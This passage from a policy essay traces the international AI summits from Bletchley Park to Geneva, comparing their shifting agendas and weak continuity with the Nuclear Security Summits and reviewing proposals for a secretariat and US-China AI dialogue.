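Leaders have also been meeting about artificial intelligence since November 2023, when British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited governments and companies to Bletchley Park. Sunak lost office eight months later, but the meetings continued under hosts who renamed them and largely changed their subjects.

### Four summits and the next one

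| Summit | Leader in the chair | Who led preparations | Stated priorities | Main outputs | Who declined to sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | Rishi Sunak | Henry de Zoete, with Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black as Sunak's representatives | Safety of the most advanced AI | Bletchley Declaration; a scientific report; a statement on safety testing | None of the invited governments |
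| AI Seoul Summit, 21–22 May 2024 | Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak | De Zoete for Britain | Safety, innovation, inclusion | Safety commitments by 16 companies; a plan for a network of safety institutes | China (ministers' statement) |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | Emmanuel Macron, with Narendra Modi | Anne Bouverot | Public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, governance | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI; investment announcements | United States, Britain |
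| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Narendra Modi | India's IT ministry, under its secretary, S. Krishnan | Seven themes, including growth, skills and wider access to AI | New Delhi Declaration; two company commitments; investment pledges | No G7 member, nor China |
| Geneva AI Summit, 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland's president for 2027 | Fabiola Gianotti | Prosperity for all; trustworthy and safe use | Not yet held | Not yet held |

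Much of the detail on the first two meetings comes from *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo published at Oxford that calls both successful. De Zoete, one of the memo's main authors, was Sunak's AI adviser and had led Britain's preparations, so he was partly judging his own work.

Britain invited 28 participants, including the European Union, to the ministers' day at Bletchley, and all of them, including China, signed the declaration. The second day was for a smaller group of leaders. The French expected more than 90 countries in Paris.

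The number of governments that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration depends on the date of the count. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives 88 countries and international organisations, which Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) breaks down into 86 countries and two organisations. Within days, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported 89 countries and the EU, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91 endorsers. The declaration contained no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah points out, so governments could join late without taking on specific obligations.

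China, the United States and Britain have each refused to sign one summit text but signed the others. China stayed out of the ministers' statement in Seoul, while the United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris but signed in New Delhi a year later. None of the three seems to reject the summit series itself.

### From frontier safety to development

The Bletchley summit focused on the safety of "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models. By New Delhi, the focus was mainly on what AI could do for economic growth and poorer countries. The hosts caused most of this change, but domestic politics and the wider membership also contributed.

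Velasco and colleagues report that the Seoul summit had the same 28 participants and the same format as the previous one, but added innovation and inclusion to safety on the agenda. Because the guest list had not grown, the additions very likely came from the host, South Korea, which had an AI industry to promote as well as risks to discuss. Samsung was among the companies that signed the safety commitments there.

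The larger change came in Paris. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes a shift from an exclusive focus on safety to "action", by which the organisers meant getting people and businesses to use AI. The French chose this new agenda, lengthened the guest list, and created separate tracks for subjects such as the future of work. Macron announced 109 billion euros of investment in French AI as the summit opened.

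Velasco and colleagues had already described the French tracks in a memo dated January 2025, so Donald Trump's return to office three weeks before the Paris summit does not explain them. It does explain why the United States refused to sign the summit's text. Joe Biden's administration had signed at Bletchley and in Seoul, but Trump's vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris audience that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. Britain also had a new government, which complained that the text was unclear about global governance and did not address national security enough.

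In New Delhi, the host and the members had similar priorities. India wanted investment and wider access to computing power and data. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that investment pledges totaled about $200 billion and that, on the sidelines, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains.

But many of the governments attending would probably have asked for a development agenda under any host. Before the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, it asked participants what mattered most. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, equipment and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. A summit of ninety governments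 is therefore likely to drift towards development unless someone keeps it on another subject.

Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) criticises the result, arguing that safety and security once defined the agenda but now compete with promises to speed up AI and spread it more widely. However, trustworthy AI was one of the declaration's seven themes, and Fortune classes the two voluntary commitments companies made in New Delhi as safety commitments.

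The Swiss have partly returned to the earlier emphasis on safety. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and makes safe use one of two priorities. Their plans have also changed. In February 2026, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*, President Guy Parmelin said the summit would concentrate on international law and urged smaller nations to organise so that a few powers would not control AI governance. In June, Swiss officials still spoke of a rules-based international order, according to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026). The Federal Council's August announcement does not mention international law.

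Parmelin announced the summit while in New Delhi, but Switzerland changes its president every January, so he will not be there as president to defend his original idea.

### What became of Sunak's initiative

Sunak had announced the first summit in June 2023. On 22 May 2024, the second day of the Seoul summit, he called a general election, which he lost on 4 July. De Zoete left Downing Street the same month.

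Sunak had never planned for Britain to keep running the series, so his loss of office explains only part of what followed. The British announced at Bletchley that South Korea would co-host a smaller meeting within six months and that France would host the next full in-person summit. Obama also let another country host his second summit, but he kept enough influence over the series to call a fourth.

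The next prime minister, Keir Starmer, kept the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak had founded to test advanced models, but renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after refusing to sign the summit declaration in Paris. Britain continued to attend the summits as an ordinary participant. Its deputy prime minister, David Lammy, went to New Delhi, where he met Parmelin, according to the Swiss government.

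Some of the government action that Bletchley encouraged abroad did not last. In November 2023 the Carnegie Endowment credited the summit with spurring other governments to act, and cited an American executive order issued days earlier that required certain companies to disclose when they were training very powerful models. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. In June 2026 he signed a new order that sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release.

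Sunak's initiative therefore continued as a series of meetings, but Britain stopped leading it and later hosts replaced its original subject. Its most durable parts were technical and did not require a prime minister's involvement.

### The same jobs in the two series

| Job | Nuclear Security Summits | AI summits |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a goal beyond one meeting | Obama's four-year goal | No goal common to all the hosts |
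| Drafting the text | The host and American officials, then all the sherpas | The current host, in consultation with other governments |
| Following up pledges | Progress reports at the next summit, and pressure from Washington | Mostly outside organisations |
| Persuading reluctant leaders | Obama, his staff and American embassies | Each host, with whatever influence it has |
| Calling the next meeting | Obama | Countries that volunteer |

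The AI summits came closest to setting a lasting goal in Seoul, where sixteen companies promised that by the Paris summit they would publish plans for managing severe risks from their models. Much like the deadlines at the nuclear summits, this one made the companies prepare something for a fixed date.

According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the companies also promised to have testers attack their models in search of weaknesses and to protect the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. All sixteen made the same promises, which should make their records easier to compare than those of governments that each chose their own nuclear pledges.

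France inherited the Seoul deadline but had built its summit around other subjects, so it had less reason to press late companies. In the nuclear summits, American officials had a stake in earlier pledges even when South Korea or the Netherlands chaired.

The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft of the New Delhi text, which member states' officials received with the number of countries left blank. Governments evidently see and discuss the AI summit texts before the leaders arrive, as they did with the nuclear texts in the sherpa meetings. But each host of an AI summit appoints a new team, and the members have held very different jobs. Bouverot was a presidential envoy with a background in telecommunications, and Gianotti is a physicist who ran CERN, the particle physics laboratory. De Zoete is the only lead official in the table who worked on two summits.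 No government's negotiator has had a lasting formal role in the text, as Holgate did.

Nobody has taken on persuading absent or reluctant leaders across several AI summits. Macron could not get Trump's government to sign in Paris. It signed in New Delhi, but that text required very little. The nuclear organisers also weakened their communiqués, but they could also seek commitments through Washington's country-by-country wish lists. No AI summit host has run anything comparable.

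### What carries over between summits

Governments at Bletchley commissioned a scientific assessment of advanced AI, now called the International AI Safety Report. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has led it from the start. According to Wiggin's *International AI Safety Report published* (2026), the February 2026 edition is the second full report, after one in January 2025, so experts have completed a full report before each of the last two summits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names the UK AI Security Institute as its secretariat, so Sunak's institute still does some of the summit series' most regular work under another name.

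The nuclear sherpas had to begin every cycle by explaining what nuclear security was, whereas the report gives each new AI summit host the same starting point. But a host can accept the report's evidence and still choose another subject for its summit, as India did weeks after the second edition appeared.

The report also has a competitor in the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body that presented its first findings in Geneva in July 2026. Bengio also co-chairs the panel. In November 2023 the Carnegie Endowment hoped the Bletchley assessment might grow into a permanent organisation. The UN panel, with its three-year mandate, is closer to that than anything the summits have created.

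The network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, is the second initiative to have lasted. Its members agreed on the idea in Seoul. In January 2025 Velasco and colleagues listed nine countries and the EU's AI Office as members, including the United States, Britain, South Korea and Kenya but not China.

The network still exists, although few of the original names remain. The American institute has become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Both new names omit the word "safety", but the work has continued. In May 2026 the American centre announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. These are national agreements, so they show that one member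 is active but not how much the members do together.

### Seoul as second host

South Korea hosted the second summit in both series and widened the agenda both times. In 2012 it added the link between nuclear safety and security, over American objections. In 2024, as co-host with Britain, it helped add innovation and inclusion. Velasco and colleagues treat the 2024 summit as the precedent for discussing AI's opportunities alongside its risks while keeping the focus on advanced AI.

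Both Seoul summits also let willing participants go further than the rest. The first gift baskets appeared there in 2012. Similarly, in 2024, sixteen firms made commitments that no government had to approve. Velasco and colleagues call this the first agreement to include such a geographically wide range of advanced AI companies. A Chinese firm signed it even though the Chinese government did not join the ministers' statement.

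Some fifty delegations gathered in Seoul in 2012, most of them with a leader or senior minister, while in 2024 a small group of leaders met by video. Lee Myung-bak had nearly two years to prepare, but the 2024 organisers had about six months, which probably left less time to negotiate a new direction. A co-host that had designed the first AI summit was also there to defend its direction.

At their second summits, the two series looked fairly similar. Each had a founder who was still in office and involved, and a Korean host who broadened the agenda without abandoning it. They diverged at the third summit. Obama attended the 2014 summit in The Hague, and his officials had been working with the Dutch for more than a year. By the time of the Paris summit, Sunak and his adviser had been out of office for seven months.

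### How strong is the contrast?

The nuclear summits also changed hosts, and the AI summits' hosts have overlapped, so the contrast between one committed president and a string of unconnected hosts is too simple. Sunak co-chaired in Seoul, and Modi co-chaired in Paris before hosting the next summit. Switzerland plans to work with the United Arab Emirates, which will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

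The one gap in this chain is between Seoul and Paris, which is also where the subject changed most. This fits the idea that a continuing leader helps a summit keep its focus. It is only one case, though, and Macron might have held the summit he wanted even if Sunak had still led Britain. The agenda still moved towards development between Paris and New Delhi, although the leader who chaired the New Delhi summit had co-chaired the one in Paris.

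No government has helped prepare every AI summit while keeping the same aims. Obama chaired only two of the four nuclear summits, but his officials helped revise the texts for the other two and could object when a host strayed too far, which is how they limited South Korea's proposal on nuclear safety. Britain has attended every AI summit but has not played that role since 2024.

Obama also had the embassies, money and technical teams of the United States, which no British prime minister could match. Comparing him with Sunak therefore can't separate the effect of a committed leader from that of a powerful country. Even with eight years in office, Sunak would have needed the American and Chinese governments to agree on anything important, because most of the leading AI companies are in those two countries.

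Nuclear security and AI also differ as subjects. The list of useful steps in nuclear security hardly changed between 2010 and 2016, and once uranium has left a country, it needs no further attention there. AI systems change within months, and companies own most of them. Far more people were using AI by 2026 than in 2023, and some of the changes to the AI summits' agenda may have been a reasonable response to that. But the hosts could have responded without dropping the safety of advanced models from the agenda, and the risks that had brought ministers to Bletchley had grown in the meantime.

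The AI summits have met more often than the nuclear summits did, with four meetings in 27 months rather than six years. Hosts for the AI summits are settled until 2028, and the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* reports that, according to Swiss officials, Japan is also interested in hosting. Each host can put its own priorities on the programme, which makes the summit worth hosting and may be part of the reason the meetings continue.

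### Proposals for continuity, and the objections

Velasco and colleagues argue that securing lasting political will is the main difficulty and will matter more than any particular institution. Firmer rules would help the summits build on one another, but could also take away the freedom that attracts heads of government to hosting. They credit that freedom with much of the early success, but acknowledge that the real cause may have been the personal efforts of the British and French leaders.

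Their proposals try to add some structure without driving leaders away.

The memo compares three levels of secretariat support. The lightest leaves nearly everything to the host, as the Group of Seven does, and risks losing records and experience with each new host. A fully independent office would give the most continuity, but it would cost money, require long negotiations and might favour the place or organisation that housed it. China, for example, does not belong to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), so it might distrust a secretariat there. The memo recommends the middle option, a small core team that stays for several summits while each host adds its own people.

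Most summits with a secretariat, such as the annual UN climate conferences, grew out of an existing treaty or organisation. Governments at the AI summits would instead have to create a secretariat after the meetings had begun, and agree who controls it when about ninety of them are used to attending. The decline of the nuclear Contact Group after 2016 also suggests that a secretariat alone may not keep ministers interested.

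The past, present and future hosts could agree a common agenda for about 18 months, as three successive holders of the European Union's rotating presidency do. This would need no new organisation, but the largest of the three could dominate, and each host would be less free to respond to events. The present trio would be India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. The companies that build the most capable models are based elsewhere, so these hosts could protect an agenda more easily than they could carry it out.

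Under a fixed core agenda, one track of each summit would always deal with the governance of advanced AI, and the host would choose the subjects of a second, more open track. In *The AI Summit Series*, Velasco argues for tying the main agenda closely to the work of the safety institutes. In a later memo, she and her colleagues warn that China and other countries outside the institutes' network might then feel excluded.

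The core track would also need a membership list. Velasco and colleagues suggest sixteen possible members, including the United States, China, India and the EU. None is African or Latin American, although Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all attended the Bletchley summit. They accept that such a group might look elitist, but answer that the second track would be open to others. States left out of the nuclear summits resented their exclusion, which suggests that an open second track may not be enough.

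**A better way to choose hosts.** The memo proposes that countries bid to host, with regions taking turns and each host chosen two years ahead, but bidding favours rich countries. GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* suggests that it may be important for the host to have leading AI companies on its territory. It recognises that this rules out most of the world, so it proposes pairing such a country with another one. Pairing seems the most practical of these ideas because Britain and South Korea have already tried it, but the United States would have to want to host.

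Governments have adopted few of these proposals. The memo called for work on a secretariat to begin within six months. A year and a half later, in July 2026, an update titled *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) found that hosts still set the agendas and the secretariat was still ad hoc. Hosts are now known further ahead, as the memo recommended, but they volunteered rather than being elected by a core group.

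Smaller efforts are under way. In *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, promises to track what participants have pledged at each summit. It can publish a list of broken promises, but a prime minister can ignore that list more easily than a question from a president. The Swiss say they want to establish "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). This is close to the request in the memo, though the Swiss have not explained what the processes would be.

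Leicht, in *What AI Summits Are For*, doubts that any such reform would change much. He thinks America and China will govern the technology themselves for the foreseeable future and resist others' attempts to set its pace, so the summits are useful mainly as places to talk. He may underrate them slightly, because the Seoul summit obtained safety promises from sixteen companies. But his objection applies to every proposal above, since a secretariat or a trio of hosts could keep safety on the agenda without bringing the two governments closer to an agreement.

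### Trump, Xi and the missing champion

Neither Trump nor the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, has attended any of the AI summits, and they have dealt with AI mostly between themselves. In September 2026 they agreed to open a dialogue on AI, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because it prefers the term "superintelligence" to "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it would meet by November.

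On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told an audience in New York that he expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in control, and to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry*, 2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the channel was working yet.

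The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. China's account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

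Unwritten promises are hard to check. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* reports that Xi and Obama agreed in 2015 not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, and that the agreement was short-lived because neither side could enforce it. It recommends starting with one or two narrow subjects, as the two governments did with nuclear command and control in 2024.

Trump is unlikely to champion a wider process. In Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good" and said it needed careful watching, but he also said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation". At the UN's Geneva dialogue in July, a White House adviser represented his government and spoke mainly about growth and adoption.

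Xi has shown more interest in the role. Tanner and colleagues describe him as positioning China as "a champion of multilateral AI cooperation", which is the closest any of these authors comes to naming a champion. But he is promoting a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with a planned headquarters in Shanghai. By July 2026, twenty-nine countries had signed the agreement to establish it. A Chinese-led organisation might give AI diplomacy the permanent staff that the summits lack, but Washington would be very unlikely to accept it as the common forum.

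Velasco and colleagues put political will ahead of institutions but do not name a leader who might supply it. They divide their remedies among hosts, committees and staff. That may be realistic, since the two presidents with the most influence over AI companies have put their effort into other channels. Those channels also depend on personal ties. Trump, who has two years left in office, told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things".
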